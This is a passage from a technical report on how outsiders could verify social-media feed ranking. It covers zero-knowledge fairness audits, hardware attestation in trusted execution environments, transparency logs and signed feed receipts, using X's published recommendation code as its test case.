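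For a feed, an "error" could be a matched pair whose scores differ by more than m. The result would then cover all pairs, including those the auditor didn't draw, but only as an overall rate. An author who appears in one of every 100,000 pairs has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. An auditor who suspects a problem with particular authors should therefore draw a separate sample from those authors.

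### AudiFair

*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni et al., 2026) combines commitments, coin tossing and zero-knowledge proofs into a fairness audit based on this principle. Coin tossing is a way for two parties who distrust each other to agree on a random number. In the textbook version, the platform picks a number, say 7, and publishes a commitment to it. The auditor then announces its own number, say 5. The platform opens its commitment, and both add the numbers and keep the last digit, which is 2. Each party had to choose its number without seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one of them chose at random. With much longer numbers, the result can determine which test cases a public program generates or selects.

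AudiFair is designed to provide four guarantees:

- The model stays hidden from the verifier.
- A dishonest provider can't get a model that breaks the fairness rule through the audit undetected.
- The whole audit takes place before the model goes into use, without real users or their data.
- The test data come from a transparent process that no dishonest party can manipulate.

The fourth guarantee also protects the platform, because an auditor who could choose the test cases freely might pick the few on which a fair model looks bad.

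Masserova and colleagues tested AudiFair on decision trees, XGBoost and neural networks. For an XGBoost model of 100 shallow trees and 10,000 test cases with ten pieces of information each, the proof took 42 seconds to make and 2 seconds to check. That is about 4 milliseconds per case, which is fast enough for routine use. Proofs for a feed's ranking network take much longer. One server would need 41 days to prove 10,000 scores from Twitter's older ranker, and twice as long for matched pairs.

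### Checking some of the answers

A platform may not have to prove every test result. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies audits in which the model's owner does most of the evaluation and the auditor rechecks a small part. In the simplest version, the owner reports a yes or no for each test case, and the auditor checks some of them at random.

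To shift the reported rate by one percentage point, the owner has to falsify at least 1% of the answers, so each random check has at least a 1% chance of finding a false one. After 300 checks, the chance of having found one is at least 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To detect a shift of size g, the auditor needs a number of checks proportional to 1/g, while the number of test cases is proportional to 1/g². Couteau and colleagues proved that, in general, neither number can grow more slowly if the test cases come from a real population.

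The method of Couteau and colleagues assumes that the auditor can query the model and that the owner can't change it during the audit. A platform with a secret model could meet both conditions by committing to its weights and all its answers, then proving inference only for the cases the auditor picks. For Twitter's older ranker, 300 proofs would take one server about 30 hours instead of 41 days. The platform would have to reveal its yes-or-no answers, which give away much less than the scores. Couteau and colleagues name combining their method with cryptographic proofs as one of the most important directions for further work.

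The method also allows for some disagreement between the platform and the auditor, which matters if people have to judge whether a recommended video is "satisfying" or harmful. The audit works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement. For example, if their reviewers differ on 3% of cases, the audit can't reliably detect a shift of less than 6 percentage points.

### Fresh data for every audit

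Needing fresh test data for each new model is a particular problem for a feed, because each real test case includes a viewer's history. An auditor would need thousands of new histories each time, from volunteers or from the platform's own records, which the platform might have altered.

Artificial viewers are easier to replace. A public program can generate them from a random number that nobody could have known when the platform committed to its model, such as a later lottery result. Couteau and colleagues point out that the platform then has to evaluate the model on these viewers only once, and any number of auditors can check its answers. But the result applies to the artificial population, so if the program represents some group of viewers badly, the audit may miss how the model treats that group. This risk is greatest for small groups.

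Another solution is to audit the requests that a service receives while it is running. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes OATH, which certifies whether a hidden model treated groups fairly on the data it received. Commitments to the queries let the auditor confirm that the queries are genuine. OATH uses a "cut-and-choose" method, in which the provider fixes many answers and must then prove a random selection of them. The certificate remains relevant if the users or their behaviour change, whereas an audit before release covers only the population the auditor had in mind. However, real users must take part, and the model has already affected them by the time an audit finds a problem.

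## Attested hardware: having the processor vouch for the ranking code

One server would need 41 days to prove 10,000 scores from Twitter's older ranker. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could certify the same scores in little more than the model's normal running time, because it runs the ordinary program instead of a circuit. But the processor attesting to the program would probably be in the platform's own data centre.

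### The steps of remote attestation

Most current TEEs are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer implemented in software, with its own operating system. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the server's operator never receives. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, gives the general procedure for attestation, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company revised in October 2026, gives the details for AMD processors. For a ranking server, the steps would be:

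1. The platform starts the virtual machine. The processor hashes the initial contents of its memory, including the firmware and the core of the operating system. This hash is the measurement.
2. Each layer of software checks the next before loading it. The start-up program contains the expected hash of the main file system, and a program in that file system checks the ranking application and adds its hash to the evidence.
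3. A program inside the TEE creates a new pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and its own firmware versions, and that is tied to the new public key, the random number and the application's hash. It signs with a key derived from a secret built into the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature against certificates that lead back to the chip maker. It rejects the report if the maker has revoked a certificate or if the firmware is out of date.
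6. The verifier compares the hashes with those of the published software.

If everything matches, only the published software in a genuine TEE can hold the private key, so any ranking signed with that key came from that software. The random number stops the platform from reusing an old report.

### Reproducible builds

A hash identifies a program without describing it. If the platform publishes only the hash, the verifier learns just that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura puts it.

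Publishing the source code doesn't fully solve this, because the processor hashes the compiled program rather than the source. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time, and a single different byte changes the whole hash. In a reproducible build, the developers fix the compiler version, the libraries, the timestamps and any other details that could vary, so that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then read the code, compile it and compare the resulting file's hash with the one in the attestation report. Someone still has to read the code because, as Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues point out in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, users who can identify the code in a TEE still need evidence that it is trustworthy.

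Nobody could do this with X's August release. Some of its thresholds are placeholders, so a program built from the public code would have a different hash from the one on X's servers even if every other line were the same. X could move the secret values into a separate file for the public code to load and hash. Outsiders would then know whether the values had changed, but not what they were, and X could hide a preference in any secret file that affects the ranking.

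Imamura proposes running public tools inside TEEs when a program's source must stay secret. One tool compiles the source and produces a signed record linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program, a method that Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. Another analyses the same source and signs its findings. Imamura's prototype covers only the analysis, and scans a Python script for security flaws. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) places an AI auditor with public source code inside the TEE to examine a private codebase. A company could run many such audits and show only the favourable results, so Imamura recommends that verifiers state in advance which audits they require.

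### Why graphics processors need their own protection

Ranking models usually run on GPUs, which a TEE in the main processor doesn't cover. The operator could copy the weights on their way to the GPU or alter the GPU's firmware to return different predictions.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have therefore had a confidential-computing mode since the H100. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed and produces its own attestation report. The virtual machine checks this report before trusting the GPU, and in Meta's system it shuts down if the check fails. The two then encrypt all data passing between them, and the GPU closes the debugging connections that could expose its contents.

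The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, so Meta relies partly on the difficulty of tapping fast memory inside the chip package. When a model runs on several H100s, they exchange data unencrypted, though NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt those links. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a customer who uses part of an eight-GPU Blackwell server can't yet verify the software that controls the connections between the GPUs, because the attestation report doesn't cover it.

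### A secret model under public code

Imamura describes an arrangement for language models in which the server's code is public and only the weights are secret. A platform could adapt it to ranking:

1. The platform checks the TEE's attestation report, encrypts the weights W and the random number r with the TEE's public key, and sends them in.
2. The public code decrypts them, calculates the commitment c = H(W, r) and adds c to the evidence that the processor signs.
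3. For each request, the code runs the model on the viewer's history and the candidates, applies the declared scoring rule and sorts the posts.
4. The code signs the order, together with a hash of the inputs.

The verifier can rely on c because the measured code calculated it. A bonus for a favoured author would have to appear in the public source, unless the model had learned it. The platform also has to store the weights as plain numbers, because some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Meta doesn't use those formats for this reason.

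This arrangement supports the identity and scoring claims, and it can include steps that are awkward to put in a circuit. The model keeps its normal arithmetic, so the small probabilities of rare actions don't round to zero. The step that skips posts too similar to others can run as it does now. A TEE can also run the declared training program and sign the hash of the resulting weights, which supports the training claim. But if the platform has planted a preference in the training data, a model trained in a TEE will still learn it.

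### What Apple and Meta let outsiders check

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It is meant to stop anyone but the user, including Apple, from reading the request. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to list the measurements of all the code in a transparency log and to publish every production build within 90 days. Anyone can examine a build and run a slightly modified version on a Mac. Apple publishes only some of the source code, so researchers mostly have to work from compiled programs.

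The user's device does the routine checking by encrypting each request so that only servers that attest that they run publicly listed software can read it. If Apple switched to unlisted software, its customers' devices would stop sending requests.

Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips. The security firm Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that users' guarantees were limited because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. A platform that ranked its feed on chips of its own design would face the same objection. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation now depends on at least two independent vendors.

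Meta's Private Processing does a similar job for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs. It keeps the models and system prompts (standing instructions to a model) private, so outsiders see only hashes of them. WhatsApp checks the attestation report on each connection. Users can export a record of their requests, with the attestation reports and hashes of what the servers had loaded.

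For a feed, those private items would matter most. If Meta replaced a model, the log would contain a new hash, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the new model wrote better summaries or slanted ones. Neither company set out to prove what its models optimize, but their systems are evidence that ordinary phones can check attestation automatically. A social network's app could do the same each time it loaded a feed.

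*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of high severity, that Trail of Bits found in Meta's system before its launch. The system loaded one settings file after taking the measurement, so an insider could have used that file to run malicious code without invalidating the attestation report. In a ranking server, a file like this could replace the declared action weights. The reports also lacked the verifier's random number, so an attacker who had broken into a TEE once could have reused its report indefinitely.

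Trail of Bits also rated the servers' failure to verify the GPUs' attestation and the lack of reproducible builds as high-severity issues. Meta fully fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce the software when Trail of Bits described the audit in April 2026.

### Audits inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for an AI company and an auditor to test a model without trusting each other. It has three stages:

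- **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, a TEE first converts it to a version with less precise weights and signs a record that links the hashes of the two versions.
- **Audit.** The company sends its encrypted model into a new TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the tests and releases only the overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and data.
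- **Use.** A TEE that serves users loads a model only if its hash matches the audit record. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit result, the user's prompt and the reply.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores outside an enclave and 202 on a GPU. The enclave's protection reduced speed by about 10%, and the lack of a GPU caused most of the slowdown relative to the GPU run.

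The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a shorter context. A signed record of the conversion proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. Feeds are especially sensitive to differences in behavior because small changes in predictions can reorder posts, so an auditor should insist on testing the full model.

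*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that Google allowed on one of its commercial models in August 2026, using protected GPUs. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluator AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public models and data. The 2026 test ran on Google's own cloud, so Google operated the machines used to test its model.

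No one seems to have published a test of a social-media recommender in a TEE. The nearest work is probably *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to AI systems that help assess grant applications. An applicant, like someone whose post has disappeared from view, has reason to want to know that the approved software was used.

### How much speed a TEE costs

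Published measurements vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) covers H100 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers the newer B200, and Yin and Wang tested the B300.

| Tests | GPU | Task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Running language models | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running language models, well configured | 1–3% |
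| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running language models, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Running language models | 13–27% |

Both Blackwell studies come from companies in the confidential-computing business, and Yin and Wang ran their main tests only once. But the two teams agree that communication causes the slowdown. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down, and Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the lost time in their tests went to moving data between the main processor and the GPU, because the system has to encrypt the data and copy it through a staging area. Changing a single setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test. Asad and Grunseid found an extra delay each time the main processor sends the GPU a command, and a separate delay from encrypting the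 traffic between GPUs, which accounts for all of the slowdown in training.

A rough calculation suggests that a feed could keep the delay from protected GPU transfers small by sending posts in a single batch. Suppose a request sends the GPU 2,000 posts, each described by 1,000 16-bit numbers, or 4 MB in total. Yin and Wang measured transfer rates of 55.5 GB per second without protection and 11.3 GB per second with it, so the transfer would take about 0.36 milliseconds instead of 0.07. Each protected transfer also took about 0.33 milliseconds to set up, which brings the total to about 0.69 milliseconds, compared with the 100 milliseconds that Meta allows for retrieval. If the program sent each post separately, though, setup alone would take about two-thirds of a second. A recommender that keeps large tables of users and posts outside the GPU might also slow down more than these language models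 did.

Platforms would also need some spare capacity. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on. Even the worst of these losses is minor compared with the slowdown from zero-knowledge proofs, which in the Twitter tests took thousands of times longer than running the model.

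### What the verifier has to trust

*Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, treats attestation as an alternative kind of zero-knowledge proof. A public program in a TEE checks a statement about hidden data, and the processor's signed report serves as the proof. Like a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof, this can convince a verifier without revealing the data, but it rests on different assumptions.

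| | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The problems behind the proof system are hard | The chip's signature scheme and the hash function are secure |
| Program | The circuit matches the declared calculation | The measured code carries out the declared calculation |
| Keys | In systems with a trusted setup, at least one participant was honest | The chip maker has protected its root keys, and nobody has extracted a chip's signing key |
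| Hardware | No assumption | The chip isolates the program, and its firmware has no exploitable flaw |

The assumption in the program row is similarly demanding for both. An engineer can make a circuit unsound by omitting a range check, or a TEE unsound by leaving a settings file unmeasured. The TEE's program is easier to review because it is ordinary code, but a TEE requires much stronger assumptions about keys and hardware.

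Those assumptions can also fail after an audit. When researchers find a flaw in a TEE, the chip maker can issue new firmware and revoke the old version. Imamura notes that reports made under the old version then fail verification, so somebody has to repeat the calculation on an updated machine. For a platform's feed, that could mean repeating months of audits, which would be possible only if the platform still had the old models and inputs.

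### The platform under audit has the machine

The usual customer for a TEE rents a server from a cloud company and doesn't want the company to see its data. The cloud company controls the machine but has little to gain from attacking a customer and much to lose if caught. In an audit of a feed, the party whose honesty is in question controls the machine, and it has skilled engineers and as much time as it wants.

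*Beyond Training*, a review of ways to govern running AI systems, lists subverted attestation and lies about which model is running among the threats from a company that deploys a model. Fifteen of the 20 methods it reviews already have a commercial basis, but that readiness holds only if the company cooperates.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated the protections of current TEEs. According to Trail of Bits, AMD's SEV-SNP is not designed to resist all advanced physical attacks, which leaves physical security to the data centre. That arrangement is reasonable for most customers, but it is little use to an auditor when the data centre's guards work for the platform. *Attestable Audits* relies on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access, which is no longer a safe assumption.

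Apple planned for physical attacks. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the server reaches the data centre. Apple also prevents anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular server, so an attacker who broke into one machine would see only a small share of the traffic.

Spreading requests out protects privacy but wouldn't stop a platform from faking its own audit. A platform that could forge reports from one chip might use them for its entire feed. A public register of chips would make this harder. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware in its system, and Meta logs the identities of its authorized servers. With a register like these, auditors could at least notice if one chip appeared to sign more rankings than one server could compute.

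A stronger remedy is to have another company host the machines. Imamura recommends a neutral host with no reason to forge results for the platform or steal its secrets, and suggests cloud companies because they tightly control access to their data centres. Apple's arrangement with Google shows that one company can control the software while another houses the hardware. An attestation report identifies a chip but not its location, so an auditor would still need proof of where the chips were, which the host could provide by publishing a list of its chips. The host would also have to resist pressure from the platform, which might be a large customer. Moving a few machines for audits would be far less work than moving an entire feed to another company's data centres.

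Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can choose which one to trust. A platform would then have to break every TEE to fake a result that all of them confirmed. But each TEE would hold the secret weights, so a flaw in any of them could expose the model. Using several makers also protects less well if the platform keeps all the machines in its own building, because more than one maker's TEE is vulnerable to someone with physical access.

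Zero-knowledge proofs of a random sample of scores would avoid relying on the hardware. As with the spot checks of test answers, the platform would commit to the scores that its TEEs had signed and prove only those the auditor picked. The auditor would have to accept small differences between the proven and signed scores, because the circuit uses rounded whole numbers and the TEE doesn't. A hidden bonus smaller than the accepted difference would therefore pass.

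## Tying a proof to the live service: versions, inputs and the rest of the pipeline

A platform could prove every score in an audit and still show users a feed ranked by a different model. It could also run the right model on a false user history, or on a list with some posts missing. To rule out these failures, outsiders need evidence of what the live service runs, what goes into it and what users see. X has disclosed more about its feed than other social networks have, so its releases are a good test of how much of that evidence published code can provide.

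### X's releases from 2023 to December 2026

Twitter first published its feed's code on 31 March 2023. The release included programs for training the ranking models, but not the models or their data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that even the scoring rule wasn't in the code. Twitter stored the rule elsewhere because it changed so often, and had already changed the published version by the time he wrote. The company revised the code in September 2025, although Social Media Today wrote in August 2026 that it had never done so.

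On 20 January 2026, X published the first code for its present system. Elon Musk had promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The release was small, with about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines by Paul's count in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, researchers could now understand the basic architecture but couldn't check whether the feed favoured certain political content.

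The next major release came almost four months later, on 15 May. X added a program that runs retrieval and ranking together, the service that classifies posts, the code that places advertisements, and a 3 GB package containing the miniature model.

The 13 August release added the action weights and the filtering systems and made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a settings page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of account statistics that lists any labels X has applied to their account or posts that might limit their reach. X offered the page first to a random group of accounts at least a year old.

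Updates have since become more frequent. X changed the action weight for "not interested" in late September, mid-October and early November, and around the start of December in a release that modified 211 files.

### Published code and running code

In July 2026, Musk promised to let third parties check the running code, as part of a broader promise to publish X's entire codebase after a security review, according to *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026). No such check seems to have taken place by early December. Some researchers, whom X did not name, saw the ranking code before the August release, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, but reading the code early does not verify what the servers run.

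The public code also omits some settings. In November, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Its servers now look up those labels for the top 200 posts while building a feed, and according to X's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. The final setting needed to apply this rule is missing from the public code. With the August action weights, a labeled post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.17 if the setting is off and 0.02 if it is on, ignoring other actions. The setting is probably on, since there would be little reason to look up the labels otherwise, but outsiders can't confirm it.

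The public code also contains other features that are switched off. One would cut the score of a post from an unfamiliar account by 70% if the post drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes. X could turn this feature on for its own servers without changing anything the public can see.

Remote attestation could establish which program and settings are running, if X published or committed to everything the program loads. The rest of the evidence has to come from elsewhere:

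| What needs evidence | State of the technique | Who could supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All users face the same commitments | In wide use for website certificates | Users' apps and independent observers |
| Updates and experiments follow a rule | Simple to build from existing parts | Each user's app |
| The inputs are true | Works for deliberate actions, less well for passive ones | The viewer's app, authors and other users |
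| No eligible post is missing | Practical for followed accounts, expensive for search | Authors |
| Filters and boosts follow declared rules | Practical for fixed rules, harder for AI classifiers | Account owners and attested hardware |
| The delivered feed is the proved feed | Simple to build | The viewer's app or a browser extension |

### The same commitment for everyone

A platform could publish one commitment to auditors and another to everyone else. A transparency log prevents this by putting all commitments in one public list. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains, which the operator signs. To prove that an entry is in a list of eight, the operator supplies three hashes, which anyone can combine with the entry to recompute the root. For a list of a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. Another short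 proof shows that today's list contains all of yesterday's in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A feed app would refuse any ranking whose model commitment was not in the log.

The platform could still keep two logs, showing auditors one root for the first 1,000 entries and everyone else a different one. Each log would be internally consistent, but anyone who compared the two roots would have the platform's signature on both, which is proof of cheating. Users are unlikely to compare roots by hand, but independent observers can do it for them by signing each new root after checking it against the last one they signed. An app could require signatures from, say, four out of five observers. Any two groups of four have at least three observers in common, so the platform would have to corrupt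 at least three of the five to get both logs accepted.

### Updates and experiments

A log doesn't stop a platform from openly listing two models and using the better-behaved one for journalists and regulators. Platforms have a good excuse to run several models at once, because they constantly test changes on a small share of users (A/B testing).

Each log entry should therefore contain the model's commitment, the action weights, a hash of the code and settings, a start and end time, and the share of users who will get that version. A formula can then assign the users:

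b = H(user ID, s) mod 100.

Here s is a public random number that nobody could have known when the platform made the log entry. If a test covers 5% of users, those with b from 0 to 4 get the new version. Any user's app can calculate b and check that it received the right version. The platform can't steer auditors towards a particular model because it can't predict s. For an account opened during the test, the rule would need a random number generated after the account was created, since the platform could otherwise choose an ID that puts the account in the group it wants.

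This rule allows frequent updates. If the action weights are public inputs to the circuit, the platform can change the weight for "not interested" without building a new circuit. A retrained model of the same design needs only a new commitment. Without the end time, the platform could bring back an old, compliant version whenever an audit began. X reuses stored scores for up to three minutes, so the old version would have to stay valid for at least that long after a change.

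If X wants to keep a setting secret, such as the missing switch, the log entry could include a commitment to its value. Outsiders would then know that everyone on that version had the same setting, and when it might have changed, but not what it was. A dishonest platform could still log new versions faster than anyone could audit them, although this would be obvious from the log.

### True inputs

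The ranking model's main input is the viewer's history. If the platform secretly removed from that history every like the viewer gave to left-wing posts, the committed model, run correctly, would predict little interest in such posts, and the proof would still be valid.

The viewer's app can prevent this by keeping a running hash. After the k-th action aₖ, it calculates

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, aₖ)

and signs the result. The app only has to store the latest value, 32 bytes long. If the platform later dropped, added or reordered an action, the chain would end in a different value. The circuit recomputes the chain from the hidden history and checks that it ends in the value the viewer signed. Bluesky already keeps each account's public posts, follows and likes in a signed hash tree, though the company usually holds the signing key for the user.

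X's model receives a history that code builds from the viewer's actions, not a plain list of everything the viewer did. *What's missing* lists that code among the omissions from the August release. X would also have to declare the rule for building the history. Otherwise, it could leave out the unwelcome likes at this step.

Passive signals, such as how long a viewer lingers on a post, are harder to authenticate because the platform writes the app that measures them. A dishonest platform could make the app sign false times. An independent app, or one with public code and a reproducible build, would solve this. X's servers also load the viewer's followed topics, internet address and mutual follows, as well as the number of likes on each post. The viewer could confirm all of these except the like counts.

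Other users could supply evidence about those likes and about the training data. Suppose each user gets a signed acknowledgment for every like, and the user's app checks with 1% probability that the like is in the committed training log. If the platform deleted one like from each of 1,000 users on a rival's posts, the chance that no app noticed would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A platform that trains on only some of its records would have to choose them with public randomness, so that each app could tell whether its user's like should have been kept.

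None of this proves that a like came from a person. A platform could run thousands of automated accounts that liked posts by its favoured authors, and all their signatures would be valid.

### A correct ranking of 50 posts with three missing

Suppose a viewer follows Dora, a local reporter, and 53 posts are eligible for the viewer's feed. Three are Dora's, and the committed model would score them 0.061, 0.044 and 0.012. The highest score among the other 50 is 0.058. The platform removes Dora's posts before ranking and sends the other 50 to the model.

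It then proves that the committed model made all the predictions, that it applied the declared action weights, and that each of the 49 neighbouring pairs is in the right order. Every check passes because the model is in the log, the viewer's history is genuine, and the feed on the screen is the one in the proof. But the viewer sees neither of Dora's posts. The first should have been at the top, and the second would have scored 0.0275 with the August reduction for repeated authors.

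The proof must still show that the 50 posts are all the posts that should have been there. For followed accounts, the platform can prove this with a public hash tree of recent posts, sorted by author and then by time. Dora's three posts might be entries 411, 412 and 413, with an older post of hers at 410 and the next author's first post at 414. Those five consecutive entries prove that Dora wrote exactly three posts in the period, because there is no room for another. The platform would also need to prove, once per update rather than once per viewer, that the whole tree is in order.

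The proof for the feed would then have to show that every recent post by every account the viewer follows is either among the candidates or fails a declared filter. If Dora's posts were missing and no filter excluded them, the platform couldn't produce the proof. The viewer's app would have to sign the list of followed accounts, because otherwise the platform could leave Dora off it.

The platform might also try to keep Dora's posts out of the tree. When she posts, her app should therefore receive a signed promise to add the post within a fixed time, such as a minute. Certificate logs issue similar promises. If the post never appears, Dora can publish the promise as evidence.

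### Posts that only a search would find

If the viewer doesn't follow Dora, her posts can reach the feed only through Phoenix retrieval, which compares a list of numbers representing the viewer with one representing each post. In X's miniature model, each list has 256 numbers. Comparing the viewer with 10 million recent posts, an illustrative figure, would take about 5.1 billion arithmetic operations, roughly 53 times as many as Twitter's older ranker needed to score one post. That is a lot of computation to prove for every request, although a prover could save work by handling many viewers together.

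Large services usually avoid a full comparison. They use an index that directs the search to promising groups of posts and skips the rest, so it misses some good matches. A platform could prove that it searched a committed index in the declared way, but it might have built the index so that searches seldom reached Dora's posts. X has not published its live retrieval server or its indexes.

Answering a question about one post takes much less computation. For each request, the platform would commit to the viewer's list of numbers and to the cutoff, which is the match value of the weakest post the search kept. If the cutoff was 0.31 and Dora's post had a match of 0.25, the platform could prove that the post fell short by multiplying 256 pairs of numbers. If the match was 0.36, the search should have kept the post.

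One such failure would prove little, because an honest index also misses posts. Suppose the declared search finds 95% of the posts above the cutoff. In 1,000 requests where Dora's post was above it, an honest search would miss the post about 50 times. If the platform also hid the post from one viewer in ten, the post would be missing about 145 times, far too many to be chance. The platform should release only the total, since separate answers would tell Dora something about each viewer's tastes.

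Dora is the natural person to request this test because she knows the post exists and cares whether people see it, but she may not suspect that anything is wrong. A retrieval test also can't detect a preference in the model itself. If the network that represents posts has learned to represent Dora's in a way that makes them match poorly, the platform can truthfully prove that they fell below the cutoff.

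### Filters and boosts

A platform that can't silently drop Dora's posts could falsely claim that a filter removed them. This is hard to do when the filter applies fixed rules, because a circuit can check a post's age, its author or the presence of a muted word with far less computation than the model's predictions require.

The filter for posts the viewer has already seen needs more care. X's servers load a Bloom filter, a compact record made of a row of bits that all start at 0. When the viewer sees a post, the program hashes the post's ID to choose several bits and sets them to 1. It later treats any post as seen if all of that post's bits are 1, which can happen by accident. With 10,000 bits, seven bits per post and 1,000 posts seen, about half the bits are 1, and the chance that a new post looks familiar is

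(1 − e^(−0.7))⁷ ≈ 0.008.

Even an honest filter of this size would remove eight in every thousand new posts. A dishonest platform could hide Dora's post by setting at most seven extra bits, and a proof that it applied the filter correctly would still be valid. The viewer's app could catch this by rebuilding the filter from its own record of the posts it has shown.

Filters that depend on AI judgments are the hardest to check. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) examines the part of the August code that detects coordinated reply spam. A language model flags replies that look like spam, and fixed checks confirm or discard each one. When the checks confirm a reply, the system sets its ranking score to zero and adds a label that can limit its visibility. The system skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also exempts replies from accounts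 with a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and officials. X published these exemptions but withheld the instructions to the language model, to make the system harder to game.

A circuit could prove that the fixed checks and exemptions ran as published, and a TEE could attest to the language model's output. X could also commit to the hidden instructions, so that it couldn't use different ones for different people. But X could still instruct the model to treat criticism of X as spam for everyone, so someone outside the company would have to read the instructions after agreeing to keep them secret.

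Account owners could help check the labels. "Under the Hood" already gives them a list, but X compiles it, and they can't tell whether it is complete. If X committed to each account's list and the circuit accepted only labels from that list, X could not use a label to hide Dora's posts without also showing it to her. Spammers would learn about their labels too, so X might want to delay disclosing some labels.

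The last changes to the list come after ranking. Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* observes that the program inserts some items after the posts are scored. A circuit could check that the ranked posts keep their order except where a declared rule moves them, and that account suggestions appear only in their allotted places. The advertising auction is not public, so outsiders could check where an advertisement appears but not why it was chosen. A platform could therefore promote a favoured author by labelling that author's posts as advertisements, though viewers would see the label.

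### A receipt for the delivered feed

All of these proofs could describe a feed that nobody saw. To connect them to a real one, the server can send a signed receipt with each feed, containing a hash of the posts in order, the model version, the time, and commitments to the candidates and their scores. The app hashes the posts it received, compares the result with the receipt, and stores the receipt. If someone later asks for a proof, the platform has to prove the ranking in that receipt and can't substitute another. The signature also protects the platform, because a user can't fake a feed and blame the platform for it.

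The platform should issue a receipt with every feed, before anyone knows which feeds an auditor will pick. If users had to ask for a receipt first, a dishonest platform could rank honestly only for those who asked.

The app remains a weak point when the platform writes it, since it could display one list and file a receipt for another. Independent software can record what appears. In a 2023 experiment described by Nature Asia (2026), Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and collected the contents of feeds with a custom browser extension. The algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and ranked traditional news outlets lower. The recordings showed what the feed contained, but not which model or rule had produced it. An extension that also checked receipts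 could link the displayed feed to that model or rule. It would work only in a browser, so people who use X's phone app would need a version of the app that outsiders had inspected. A platform could also detect the extension and rank more carefully for the people who had installed it, so auditors would need to compare their receipts with those of other users.

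## Assistants: what can be proved about a language model's objective

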